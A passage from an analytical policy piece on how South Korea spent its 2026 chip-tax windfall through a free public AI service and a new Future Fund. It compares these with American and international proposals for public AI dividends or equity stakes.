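The ministry seems to have allowed for this. One of its officials said the 2027 budget would be enough for about 10 million users a day, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. With 2,000 chips, that is 5,000 people per chip, whereas Nam's calculation implies about 72,000. The official estimate therefore allows each person roughly 14 times as much computing as Nam's example does.

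It may still not be enough once people use agents. The person in Nam's example gets 2,000 tokens a day, but an agent that compares pension plans and fills in forms could easily produce 100,000, or 50 times as many. The government wants every citizen to have a personal agent and has promised no limits on essential use, so the service could become very expensive if it succeeds. If the money runs out, the government will probably have to ration the service through slower replies, smaller models or a narrow definition of "essential".

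The companies carry some of this risk because they must keep the core functions free even after the government-funded chips are fully used. In *무료 AI에서 돈 버는 AI로* (Yoon, 2026), an industry official says that attracting free users and making a profit are separate matters. From about March 2027, the ministry will probably give more money for computing to the team whose service people use most. This rewards a good service, but it could also reward one that keeps people chatting for no reason.

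### Who else benefits?

At least half of the service's AI use must run on models that Korean developers trained independently, and at least 30 percent must go to Korean models made by other companies. The policy expert Pranab Baruah called the plan "essentially an industrial policy" (Han, 2026, *Can AI be a public utility?*). A plan designed only to benefit users would let them choose any model, including foreign ones. President Lee's suggested AI vouchers would give users some of that choice by letting them choose among companies. Requiring Korean models may still be worthwhile, since a foreign company could raise its prices or withdraw its service, but it means that part of the benefit goes to Korean AI developers.

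Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, worries that the state could push out private firms if it builds chatbots itself, and would rather it bought Korean services. AI for Everyone partly meets this concern because private companies run it. But a start-up that sells a chatbot for 10,000 won a month may still struggle to compete with three free ones.

Free advice can also be wrong. In October the People Power Party lawmaker Kim Jang-kyom asked who would compensate an elderly person whom the service misinformed about the basic pension. *모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나* (Seo and Ahn, 2026) reports that parliament's research service had found that the state could not easily pay such compensation itself. Bae promised to make the companies' responsibilities clear. In a written reply to Kim Jang-kyom's office in November, the ministry said it would discuss including those responsibilities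 in the terms of use and letting users see the records they need to prove a mistake. Mistakes matter more in a public service than in an ordinary chatbot because people are likely to trust advice that seems to come from the government.

Even if the service works well, it can't do everything a dividend is supposed to do. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* points out that a government can decide to provide access, but whether people gain from AI depends on what it does to their work. A translator who has lost her customers to AI won't get them back by using it for free, while four million won would at least pay her rent for a few months.

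## What did South Korea do with the tax revenue?

South Korea decided to save most of the chip money. The 2027 budget, which parliament passed on 2 December 2026, includes a new Future Fund that officials expect to start with 201.5 trillion won. The government plans to keep about two thirds of this in reserve and spend about a fifth on projects in the first year. Nobody will receive a payment from the fund just for being a citizen.

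### From a Facebook post to a government fund

The presidential office had dismissed Kim Yong-beom's post as a personal opinion, but Kim kept arguing for many of its ideas. On 24 June he told the Kwanhun Club, an association of journalists in Seoul, that the country was getting richer while some of its people were being left out of its growth. He asked for a public discussion of how to use excess tax revenue and wanted a balance between investment, saving and welfare, Moon Jang-won of iNews24 reported. Kim also promised a bold programme for young people and said that very large bonuses needed some institutional standards, according to Kim Mi-kyung of Newspim.

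A day later Edaily reported a call for a state fund that would invest the excess revenue and pay every citizen a dividend, which is close to what most people would expect a "people's dividend" to be. The government instead planned a "future response fund", which presidential chief of staff Kang Hoon-sik announced on 5 July, eleven days after Kim's speech. Like Kim in May, Kang warned against spending the money carelessly, but he called it a source of investment for future generations. He wanted to use it for three industrial megaprojects, in semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines), and to help people in their twenties and thirties with housing, start-ups and jobs, according to Yi (2026), in *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*.

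The government chose its main uses for the money less than two weeks into the public discussion Kim had asked for. On 13 July President Lee named four areas: future industries, young people, the regions and education. The budget ministry published a design on 21 August. On 1 September, the day Kim left office, the cabinet approved a fund of 162.3 trillion won.

### Where does the money come from?

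Most of the money in the September plan is windfall revenue, the amount by which the budget ministry expects domestic tax revenue (most national taxes, but not customs duties) to exceed the ten-year trend. For 2027 this is 158.5 trillion won. Deposits from other government accounts bring the plan's total to 162.3 trillion, which some reports gave as the windfall revenue.

After the budget passed, a ministry official said the fund should also receive 39.2 trillion won of excess tax revenue from 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). That would bring the fund to 201.5 trillion won, almost four fifths of it tax that the government expects to collect in 2027. A shortfall as large as the one in 2023 would eliminate more than a third of the expected windfall.

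If revenue later drops below the trend, the government can move money from the fund back into the ordinary budget, as Jun (2026), in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, explains. Until then, the fund has four spending accounts and a reserve. Lim Yong-woo (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, gives the final amounts for 2027:

| Part of the fund | Trillion won | Main purposes |
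|---|---|---|
| Youth | 6.4 | Jobs and other help for young adults |
| Growth engines | 13.7 | AI, the megaprojects, and sectors such as small nuclear reactors, quantum technology and aerospace |
| Regions | 9.8 | Projects outside the capital, often run by local governments |
| Education and talent | 9.0 | Early childhood, university and adult education, and repairs to old schools |
| Reserve | 129.2 | Future projects and years when tax revenue falls |

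Part of the remaining 33 trillion lets the government issue fewer bonds.

Much of the project money doesn't pay for anything new. Parliamentary staff who reviewed the September plan found that 40.1 percent of it, 18.2 trillion won, would go to existing programmes (Yeo Dong-jun, 2026, *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*). Another 17.2 percent was for programmes that had been moved or reorganised, and only 42.7 percent was for new ones. The growth account included 350 billion won for electricity discounts that the power company KEPCO used to pay for itself. Moving an old programme into the fund frees the same amount in the ordinary budget, so the effect of the chip money depends on how the government uses the amount freed.

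### A separate fund for buying shares

The government also plans a sovereign wealth fund of 20 trillion won, separate from the Future Fund. The finance minister, Koo Yooncheol, presented it on 31 July. It would belong to the Korea Investment Corporation, a state body that until now has invested part of the country's foreign reserves abroad.

The Future Fund spends tax revenue through government programmes. The sovereign wealth fund would instead start with shares the state already owns, including about 16 trillion won in shares of state-run banks and 4 trillion won in shares that people handed over to pay inheritance and gift taxes. It would buy stakes in Korean companies in AI, chips, robotics, defence and biotechnology, vote at their shareholder meetings, and hold the stakes with no fixed end date. *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries* (Lee Yeon-woo,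 2026) cites an official as saying that the corporation's board would make the investment decisions and the government would set only the broad direction.

The government may later add surplus tax revenue from chips to the fund, which will probably need some of that money. Shares in state banks pay dividends, but the fund would have to sell the shares or borrow against them to use them to buy a stake in a robot maker. Koo hoped to open the fund in 2027, if the law was changed. His plan would give the public an indirect stake in more companies, but it didn't include a dividend for citizens.

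### Did the government change the words to avoid parliament?

In July the government replaced the term "excess tax revenue" with a new one, which the budget ministry later translated as "windfall revenue". Kim Seung-hyun of Newspim reported that the People Power Party called the change wordplay that undermined the rules of public finance.

The party had a point that the new term was convenient. The government generally has to bring parliament a supplementary budget before it can spend excess revenue. Windfall revenue is part of the next year's forecast, so the government can put it into the fund from the start. Lee Hee-kyung of the Segye Ilbo reported that officials thought the term "excess revenue" no longer fitted because they expected the money.

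I think the officials were right about that. A forecast should include a boom that everyone can see coming, and leaving it out to produce a large "excess" later would be worse. Parliament also got to vote on the fund. But after that vote, the September bill would have let the government change spending on each major item by up to 30 percent during the year without asking parliament. Across all items, that came to 13.6 of the planned 45.4 trillion won.

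The bill also relaxed the deadline for spending money on regional projects in the Future Fund. A ministry can normally carry money over for one year, and only if it has already signed a contract or made a similar commitment. The government wanted two extra years for these projects, without that condition, according to Lee Se-won (2026), in *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다…회계연도 예외 더 길게*. An official explained that building projects often run late because of design work or complaints about the site, and that local governments don't want to return the money and apply again. The extra time is reasonable for a bridge, but it also lets a ministry keep money for a bad project longer before parliament reconsiders it.

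Opposition lawmakers feared that the fund would become the government's "pocket money" or a permanent supplementary budget, and some Democratic Party members shared part of the worry. *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요”* (Park Yun-ho, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties asked for stronger parliamentary control at a hearing on 24 August. The presidential office replied that spending a lot in good years and little in bad ones would be irresponsible. That is a good argument for a reserve, but it doesn't settle who should control it.

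Some evidence suggests that the government approved projects too easily in the fund's first year. Lee Hyo-jung found that 125 of the fund's 131 spending projects, or 95 percent, went into the budget with at least as much money as the ministries had requested, although the ministries may have dropped their weaker ideas beforehand.

### What would schools and regions lose?

The definition of windfall revenue also affects how much money goes to schools and local governments. Since 1972 a fixed share of domestic tax revenue, now 20.79 percent, has gone automatically to local education offices. Local governments get another 19.24 percent. Under these formulas, about 33 trillion won of the 158.5 trillion won windfall would have gone to schools and about 30 trillion to local governments.

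The August plan would end the link for schools. Their grant would instead be the previous year's amount, adjusted for the economy's average growth over three years and for the number of children, and it could never fall from one year to the next. Local governments would keep their 19.24 percent, but the government would subtract the money for the Future Fund before calculating their share.

The ministry's case is strongest for schools. The number of Koreans aged 3 to 17 fell from 8.8 million in 2010 to 5.9 million in 2025, and there is no good reason for a primary school's funding to depend on a memory-chip shortage. The old link also hurts schools in a slump. When tax revenue collapsed in 2023, the government held back part of their grants. The new floor would prevent that.

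Regional education superintendents wanted to keep the 20.79 percent share. Budget Minister Park Hong-geun told them there would be "absolutely no reduction" in the education budget. That may be true compared with last year, but the superintendents objected to losing their share of future growth. The plan would put the savings into the education and talent account, which also serves universities and adults. In 2027 that account will spend 9 trillion won, far less than the 33 trillion won schools would have received from the windfall.

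Local governments have a better complaint, which is that much of the regional account pays for particular projects approved by the central government, whereas they can spend their ordinary grants largely as they like. A mayor who needs to repair water pipes may find that the money is for an AI cluster instead. The old formula does give regions 10.8 trillion won of the excess revenue from 2026.

### Why save while borrowing?

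On 26 November, 52 economists, including current and former heads of academic societies, criticised the plan to put 104.4 trillion won in reserve in a year when the national debt would grow by 106 trillion. Kim Woo-cheol, president of the Korean Association of Public Finance, called it borrowing 100 trillion won to build a reservoir of 100 trillion. The economists thought the government should first run a surplus and save from that.

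They also estimated the cost at about 230 billion won a year. The government had recently paid an average of 4.07 percent on its bonds, but its own example for the fund assumed a return of 3.85 percent. They applied that gap to 104.4 trillion won.

Ryu Deok-hyeon, the president's fiscal adviser, replied that the money in the fund doesn't disappear, and that the critics counted the state's debts but not its assets. He is right about the accounting. As long as the investments keep their value, borrowing to save costs the state only the difference between the interest it pays and the interest it earns. That difference is 230 billion won, or about 4,500 won per Korean, which would be a fair price for insurance if the reserve helped in a slump. There is some reason to think it would, since in 2023 the government covered part of its shortfall by taking about 20 trillion won from a fund meant for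 stabilising the currency.

The low assumed return suggests that the government had mostly safe investments in mind. To earn more than it pays on its bonds, it would have to take more risk, which worries Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University. Park Kwang-on (2026) reported in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"* that Hong described the fund as borrowing to invest in shares. Hong would rather the government cut debt and prepare for future pension costs.

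The critics make a stronger case against the reserve's size than against having a reserve. At 129.2 trillion won, it is now about one and a half times the combined tax shortfall of 2023 and 2024. Kim Hak-soo of the research institute KDI asked the government to work out how much money it needs to keep available and to put the rules for saving and withdrawing it into law.

### What happens after 2028?

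Parliament's budget office expects windfall revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. If the government kept spending 39 trillion won a year and added nothing, the 129.2 trillion won reserve would last a little over three years. Windfall revenue from 2028 would make it last longer, while a large withdrawal to cover a tax shortfall would use it up sooner. In September the government and the Democratic Party rejected warnings that the fund could run dry in four to five years. They expected to spend heavily for one or two years and then slow down, according to Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026).

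The government can cut back on building projects more easily than on yearly allowances. Both sides found support at the International Monetary Fund. According to Kwon Gu-seong of the Segye Ilbo, Democratic Party lawmaker Jung Tae-ho told a hearing on 30 October that the IMF's head had called the Future Fund a very suitable tool. But the IMF also warned that paying for permanent spending with unstable income can be dangerous.

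Parliament partly dealt with this by moving eleven programmes worth 6.9 trillion won out of the fund. They include a basic child allowance and grants for marriage and childbirth, which the ordinary budget will now pay for. This makes the fund look more like an investment fund, but the allowances still cost the same every year, and the ordinary budget also depends on tax revenue that falls in a slump.

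### What did the opposition get in December?

The People Power Party wanted parliament to delete the fund altogether and use the money to repay debt. It was in a weak position, because the fund's bill was due to reach the full chamber automatically on 1 December whether or not the committees had agreed on it. Talks between the parties failed that day and succeeded the next, hours before the legal deadline. The Democratic Party kept its fund, and the opposition got several changes:

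- The government can change each major spending item by only 20 percent without parliament's approval, down from 30 percent.
- It will cut new bond issues by a further 5 trillion won, for a total cut of 17.5 trillion.
- It may use spare money in the fund to redeem government bonds, and the 20 percent limit does not apply when it does so.
- Local governments get some of the additional funding that the party had asked for.

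The new 20 percent limit will give the Future Fund roughly the usual amount of freedom, because Korean law already sets the same limit for most government funds and allows 30 percent only for financial ones. On project spending of 39 trillion won, the limit still allows up to 7.8 trillion won.

The government is allowed to redeem bonds but does not have to. Kim Woo-cheol pointed out that if the government borrows to fill the fund and then uses the fund to repay bonds, it is paying off debt with borrowed money. It would be simpler to borrow less. The extra 5 trillion won cut reduces borrowing directly, so it is the more valuable concession. Parliament's changes should leave the national debt at 1,509.5 trillion won in 2027, or 48.0 percent of the country's annual output, instead of the 48.3 percent the government had planned.

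But the same deal raised total spending by 4.1 trillion won, to 825 trillion. The additions include childcare, jobs, housing and allowances for veterans, and the money will come from the Future Fund. A party that had campaigned for paying off debt agreed to extra spending that almost equaled the cut it had won in new borrowing. The party also helped confirm its own fear about the fund, because both parties were using it to settle a budget dispute before it had opened.

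### How much of Kim's list survived?

In May Kim had offered a list of possible uses for the money. The 2027 plans match some of them much better than others:

| Kim's suggestion | The result in December |
|---|---|
| Start-up capital for young entrepreneurs | A youth account of 6.4 trillion won; start-ups were among the aims announced in July |
| A basic income for farming and fishing communities | A regional account of 9.8 trillion won, with no general promise of an income |
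| Support for artists | No account for this |
| Stronger pensions for the elderly | No account for this |
| Education accounts for the transition to AI | An education and talent account of 9.0 trillion won, run by the government and not by individual learners |
| Paying down the national debt | 17.5 trillion won less in new bonds, and permission to redeem old ones |
| A long-term reserve | 129.2 trillion won |

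Kim got the thing he had argued for most carefully, a decision about the money before it arrived. The reserve and the help for young people also survived. Older people and artists did badly, and industry, which was not on his list of uses for the dividend, got the largest spending account. (A rural basic income already existed as a pilot scheme before his post, so it doesn't owe much to the fund either way.)

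Parents and newlyweds who qualify can get the new allowances, but these are ordinary welfare benefits. They now come from the regular budget, and a good year for Samsung won't raise them. A childless woman of 50 who rents a flat in Busan gets nothing from them, although the "all citizens" in Kim's post included her. She may benefit indirectly, from lower public debt or a new employer in her city, but parliament decides each year what the fund's money is for, and she has no share in it that she could demand from the government or defend in court.

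The government could still decide to pay people a cash bonus. Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party leader, suggested a "K-bonus" on 30 November but quickly backed away from it, and by then it was practically impossible to add a cash programme to the 2027 budget. But Lee Hee-kyung (2026) noted in *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나* that the fund's reserve could pay for one through a supplementary budget early in 2027. That would require a new vote in parliament, and recipients would have no right to a second bonus.

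## What did commentators and politicians in other countries propose?

South Korea's Future Fund belongs to the state, not to individual citizens. In the United States, several politicians and one AI company discussed something closer to personal ownership in 2026, in which the public would hold shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most foreign proposals concern these developers of AI models rather than memory chipmakers like Samsung.

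| Date in 2026 | Who proposed it | Who would pay | What they would hand over | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Noreena Hertz, British academic | The largest AI and cloud companies | A levy on profits or computing | Countries that automation hits hardest |
| 6 April | OpenAI | Not settled | Money or shares for a public fund | Every American citizen |
| 20 April | Alex Bores, candidate for Congress | Business users of AI, and AI companies | A tax on use, and rights to buy shares | Americans, if AI displaces workers |
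| 11 May | Kim Yong-beom | Korean taxpayers, at existing rates | Nothing beyond the tax they owe | All South Koreans, in various ways |
| 27 May | Elizabeth Warren, senator | Not settled | A tax on AI | Not settled |
| 2 June | Bernie Sanders, senator | Shareholders of large AI companies | Half of the shares | Americans |
| 5 June | Donald Trump, president | AI companies that agree to it | A small stake | "The American public" |

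OpenAI and Bores published before Kim, so they didn't get the idea from Korea. Sanders and Trump spoke afterwards, but nothing suggests that they got it from Korea either. In his New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders cites Norway, which was also Kim's model, along with Alaska, OpenAI and Anthropic, but never mentions Korea.

The American idea also predates 2026. Hertz (2026) recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an "American Equity Fund", which would tax large companies and private land at 2.5 percent a year and pay every adult a dividend. Altman published that plan in 2021. Fortune (2026) reported that he had also been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders went public with his proposal.

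### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's 13-page paper of 6 April suggested a fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund could invest in AI companies and in other businesses that gain from the technology, TechSpot reported, and it might pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper didn't settle who would pay into the fund, or how much. It also covered robot taxes and a four-day week. Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

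*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the US government 5 percent of the company, although the talks were very preliminary. Private investors then valued OpenAI at more than 850 billion dollars, according to *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026). Five percent of that is about 42.5 billion dollars, or 124 dollars for each of some 342 million Americans. If a fund paid out 5 percent of its value every year, each person would get about 6 dollars a year.

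OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, which would raise the total. In July, Tom's Hardware wrote that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Nolan points out that a small donation before OpenAI lists on the stock market would cost the company relatively little and earn it a lot of political goodwill. The offer could still benefit the public, but his point is a reason to compare it with what a law could require.

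In August OpenAI followed up its paper with grants to 14 independent projects, a much smaller step than handing over shares. It announced the grants in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

### Bores's insurance policy

Bores, a New York state legislator, designed his "AI dividend" to pay nothing at first. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. Payments would start only after a sustained fall in the share of people in the labour force, a squeeze on wages in the affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity without matching job growth. The money would go to direct payments, to education and help for people changing jobs, and to public bodies that oversee AI.

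Bores would raise the money in three ways. Businesses would pay a small tax on the tokens they use. Congress would make hiring cheaper and reduce tax breaks for AI investment that replaces workers. AI developers would give the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price.

Suppose a developer's shares cost 100 dollars and a warrant lets the government buy them at 300. If the share price rises to 1,000, the government gains 700 dollars per share. If it rises only to 250, the warrant is worth nothing, even though shareholders have more than doubled their money. Bores wants the purchase price set this high so that the warrants pay off only if the companies are wildly successful at replacing human labour, which is when people would most need the dividend.

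However, if several developers offer equally good models, competition could keep their prices and profits low while the models still put translators and programmers out of work. The gains would then go to the companies that use AI and to their customers, and the warrants could stay worthless. The token tax would still raise money, so it is probably the more dependable part of the plan.

Bores doesn't give the tax rate, the size of the payments or the exact thresholds. The thresholds matter most, because they determine whether the plan ever pays anyone. Kim's dividend would have paid out in Korea in 2026, when tax receipts were enormous, but Bores's probably would not have, because there was no mass unemployment. If AI destroyed many jobs during a slump in memory prices, only Bores's would pay.

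The plan was part of Bores's campaign for the House of Representatives and would need an act of Congress.

### Warren's tax and Sanders's shares

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, called for a tax on AI sixteen days after Kim's post. In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Warren (2026) warns that AI could widen the gap between the very rich and everyone else, and wants to "tax AI and invest in people". Her office's summary doesn't specify a rate or whether the tax would fall on profits, computing or something else. The choice matters because a tax on profits would collect nothing from a developer that makes a loss.

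Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a far more specific plan at the start of June and introduced it as a bill on 18 June. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, his office's summary, says that within 90 days of the law taking effect, every company with at least 200 million dollars a year in AI revenue would give half of its shares to a public fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares. Each year the fund would pay 5 percent of its value to the Treasury for measures to raise living standards, including direct payments that people could receive without first losing a job.

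In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the fund could provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. A 5 percent annual payout would cover this, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per person. But the cash payments would use all of that money, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. Sanders's office says these would come eventually, if AI companies keep growing.

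The 7 trillion dollar figure implies that the companies that would pay are worth about 14 trillion dollars, several times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were worth together. The bill covers AI data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models. Much of the money would therefore have to come from larger technology companies.

The fund in Sanders' plan would receive shares, and fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none, so it would probably have to sell shares to make its payments. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings each year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years. Companies would have to give the fund half of any new shares they issued, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), but that wouldn't replace the ones it had sold. Sanders wants the public to have both a yearly payment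 and an equal say in how the companies are run, but selling shares to fund the payment could reduce the public's say over time.

Large companies would also have to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the two parts could not share directors or lend to each other. This would be very hard for Google, which uses AI models in its search engine. The size of the fund could change by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on whether search counts as an AI business.

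Like Sanders, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, wanted the government to take half of the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's bill a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026). The bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). By October, progressives were looking ahead to the 2028 election and considering how a later government could use public stakes to advance progressive goals (Mueller, 2026).

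### Trump's "partnership"

Three days after Sanders's announcement, Trump told reporters that a public stake in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). People in the industry were talking about companies donating stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payouts.

Trump didn't say how the public would hold the shares. One possibility was to put them in "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. If all the shares went into these accounts, most adults would get nothing. Nobody had decided whether the shares would carry voting rights or who would manage them. Nolan reports that the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold them.

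Scott Stanford complained about this vagueness in an opinion piece for The Information, writing that every proposal leaves the shares with the government without specifying how citizens would ever receive any money. That is a fair description of Trump's idea but less fair to Sanders, whose bill includes a yearly payout, though Congress would still have to decide how much of it to send to people.

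Trump's plan is supposed to be voluntary, but the way the government got its stake in Intel gives reason to doubt that. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers from a lawsuit, according to which a government lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and the company's finance chief heard that "rejection will have consequences". An AI developer that needs government contracts, or permission to release a model, might feel similar pressure to agree.

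On 24 November 2026 Trump said he had considered public ownership of part of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the processors for AI, but nobody had disclosed an amount or an agreement by 26 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia* (2026). On 1 December CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* described holdings ranging from small mining firms to Intel. None of this has produced a dividend for citizens. Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no formal fund exists and that a president can't create one by order.

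### How do public shares differ from a tax?

The Economist asked in May 2026 whether taxes are enough. The answer depends on the company, because a tax on profit and a shareholding pay out at different times. Imagine a company worth 1,000, and compare a 10 percent tax on its profit with public ownership of 10 percent of its shares:

| What happens during the year | Tax on profit | Public shareholding |
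|---|---|---|
| The company earns 50 and pays it all out | State collects 5 | State receives 5 in dividends |
| The company earns nothing, but its value rises to 1,500 | State collects nothing | State's shares gain 50 |
| The company makes a loss, and its value falls to 600 | State collects nothing | State's shares lose 40 |

A corporate tax can work like a stake in a company, but only if the company makes a profit. This explains much of the difference between the Korean and American debates. Samsung and SK hynix earned record profits in 2026, so Korea could collect a large sum in tax without owning shares in them. OpenAI was losing money while its value climbed, which made its owners rich but produced very little tax revenue.

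As a shareholder, the government would also be exposed to losses. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI companies fell in value. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If a fund of 7 trillion dollars lost half its value, the yearly payment would fall from about 1,020 dollars to 510, and people who had come to rely on the money would feel the loss.

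Existing shareholders, including employees, pension funds and foreigners, would pay for the public's free shares. For example, the Korean company SK Telecom bought a small stake in Anthropic in 2023. Under Sanders's bill, it would lose half of whatever it still held, which would help fund the American dividend.

### Can the state own what it regulates?

Sanders wants shares because they usually carry votes. His commissioners could block a decision they thought would hurt the public, such as releasing a dangerous model. A government can also stop such a release by law, without owning shares, but a director would hear of the plan sooner and might stop it more quietly.

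But ownership also gives the state a financial reason to allow a model's release. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6, and news of the possible 5 percent stake came within days. Axios observed that a government with such a stake would have an interest in whether releases were limited. If a delay for safety testing cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose more than $4 billion on paper, and the loss would be visible in the share price once the company was listed.

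DeHaven makes this objection in general terms. He doubts that the federal government could stay neutral if it owned part of the AI companies it buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, a strong incentive to help the company grow.

Defenders can fairly reply that any government with a corporate tax already profits when companies do, but that tax applies to all companies alike. If OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic and Anthropic earns the same profit from them, the Treasury gets the same tax. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money, so it would have a reason to favour OpenAI in contracts and regulation. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the idea, expects this sort of damage to competition.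 Equal stakes in all the big developers would remove the reason to favour one over another, but the state would still have a reason to protect the whole group from smaller rivals and costly safety rules.

Owning part of a company could also make it harder for a government to let that company fail. After the Intel deal, James Secreto, who had worked on the chip grants under President Biden, told Fortune (2025) that "the Trump administration now owns Intel's success or failure." Sanders's bill tries to limit this problem by banning bailouts of AI companies with the fund's money. A future Congress could still rescue them with other money, and it would have more reason to if every American's yearly payment depended on those companies.

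Revenue sharing can create the same kind of conflict as owning shares. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes how the United States lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for part of the revenue. The government gets no stake or vote, but it earns money from sales that its export controls are meant to restrict.

Norway mostly avoids the problem because its fund invests abroad, in companies that other governments regulate. Korea's planned sovereign wealth fund would face it because it would hold stakes in Korean companies.

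### Which society is owed?

Some foreign commentators responded to Kim's post with arguments that weren't specific to Korea. Kuba Dziedzicki proposed a land tax, and Catherine Thorbecke defended a dividend on the grounds that billions of people had supplied the data. Enrique Dans similarly bases his case for citizen shareholders in AI on collective knowledge. If billions of people supplied the data and the knowledge, it isn't obvious why 51 million Koreans or 342 million Americans should get the money.

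Sanders argues that because AI rests on the knowledge of humanity, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity." But his bill would send the payments to Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity. If the fund shared its $350 billion a year equally among 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43. If it paid only the 800 million or so people whom the World Bank counts as extremely poor, each would get about $440 a year, or $1.20 a day. That would do far more good per dollar than paying Americans.

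A national dividend is easier to defend with arguments specific to one nation, such as that Korean taxpayers paid for Korean chip subsidies or that American taxpayers funded much early AI research. Governments also have a practical reason to keep the money in the country, because they can tax companies within their borders and have to answer to the people who live there.

Hertz asks what would happen to countries that have no leading AI company. If a call centre in Manila closes because an American model does the work, the Philippines loses wages and income tax while the profits go to California. She proposes an International AI Dividend Fund, which would charge the largest AI and cloud companies a modest levy on their profits or computing and pay the countries that automation hurt most. She admits that this would be politically difficult, and her column does not specify the rate, how to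 measure the damage or who would collect the levy. The payments would go to governments, so citizens of a corrupt country might see none of the money.

Anna Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, would pay individuals instead. The trust works on how to share wealth from AI. In *The Missing Institution*, she imagines a worldwide fund that starts with the poorest communities and expands as it gets more money. She wants each person to have a legal right to a share, unlike in Alaska, where politicians can cut the dividend. She prefers the example of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino income, protects the payments under tribal law and keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up.

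The world doesn't own OpenAI the way the Cherokee own their casino, so Yelizarova discusses several possible sources of money. One is the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal under which AI developers would promise to give away part of their profits above some very high level, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output, or more than a trillion dollars a year. Even the 638 trillion won that the Korean government expected Samsung and SK hynix to earn together in 2026 is less than half of that, so the clause would raise nothing yet. Yelizarova thinks it needs a redesign, since companies can shift or hide profits. She also considers public stakes in the companies, payments by firms that replace many of their workers, and national taxes that governments would pass on to an international fund.

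Her list of those likely to gain most from AI includes chipmakers as well as developers, so by her reasoning Korea could owe money to a global fund. That would be odd while the country was still arguing over whether its own citizens should get any, but it follows if everyone has a claim to AI's gains.

Past attempts to share taxes across borders are discouraging. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a plan to let governments tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals with customers in their countries, even if the companies have no offices there. It never took effect, largely because the United States did not ratify it. That plan only divided up the right to tax, whereas a global dividend would require the countries with the richest AI companies to give money to people who can't vote in their elections.

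### What did people in 64 countries want?

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can help govern AI, worked with the Windfall Trust to put such questions to 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the results. Participants answered fixed questions, wrote their own reasons and voted on what others had written.

The participants were not representative of the world's population. The organisers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two thirds were under 35, and 98 percent came across AI at least once a week. Each country had only about 16 participants on average, so the survey can't show what Koreans think, and the organisers don't claim it can.

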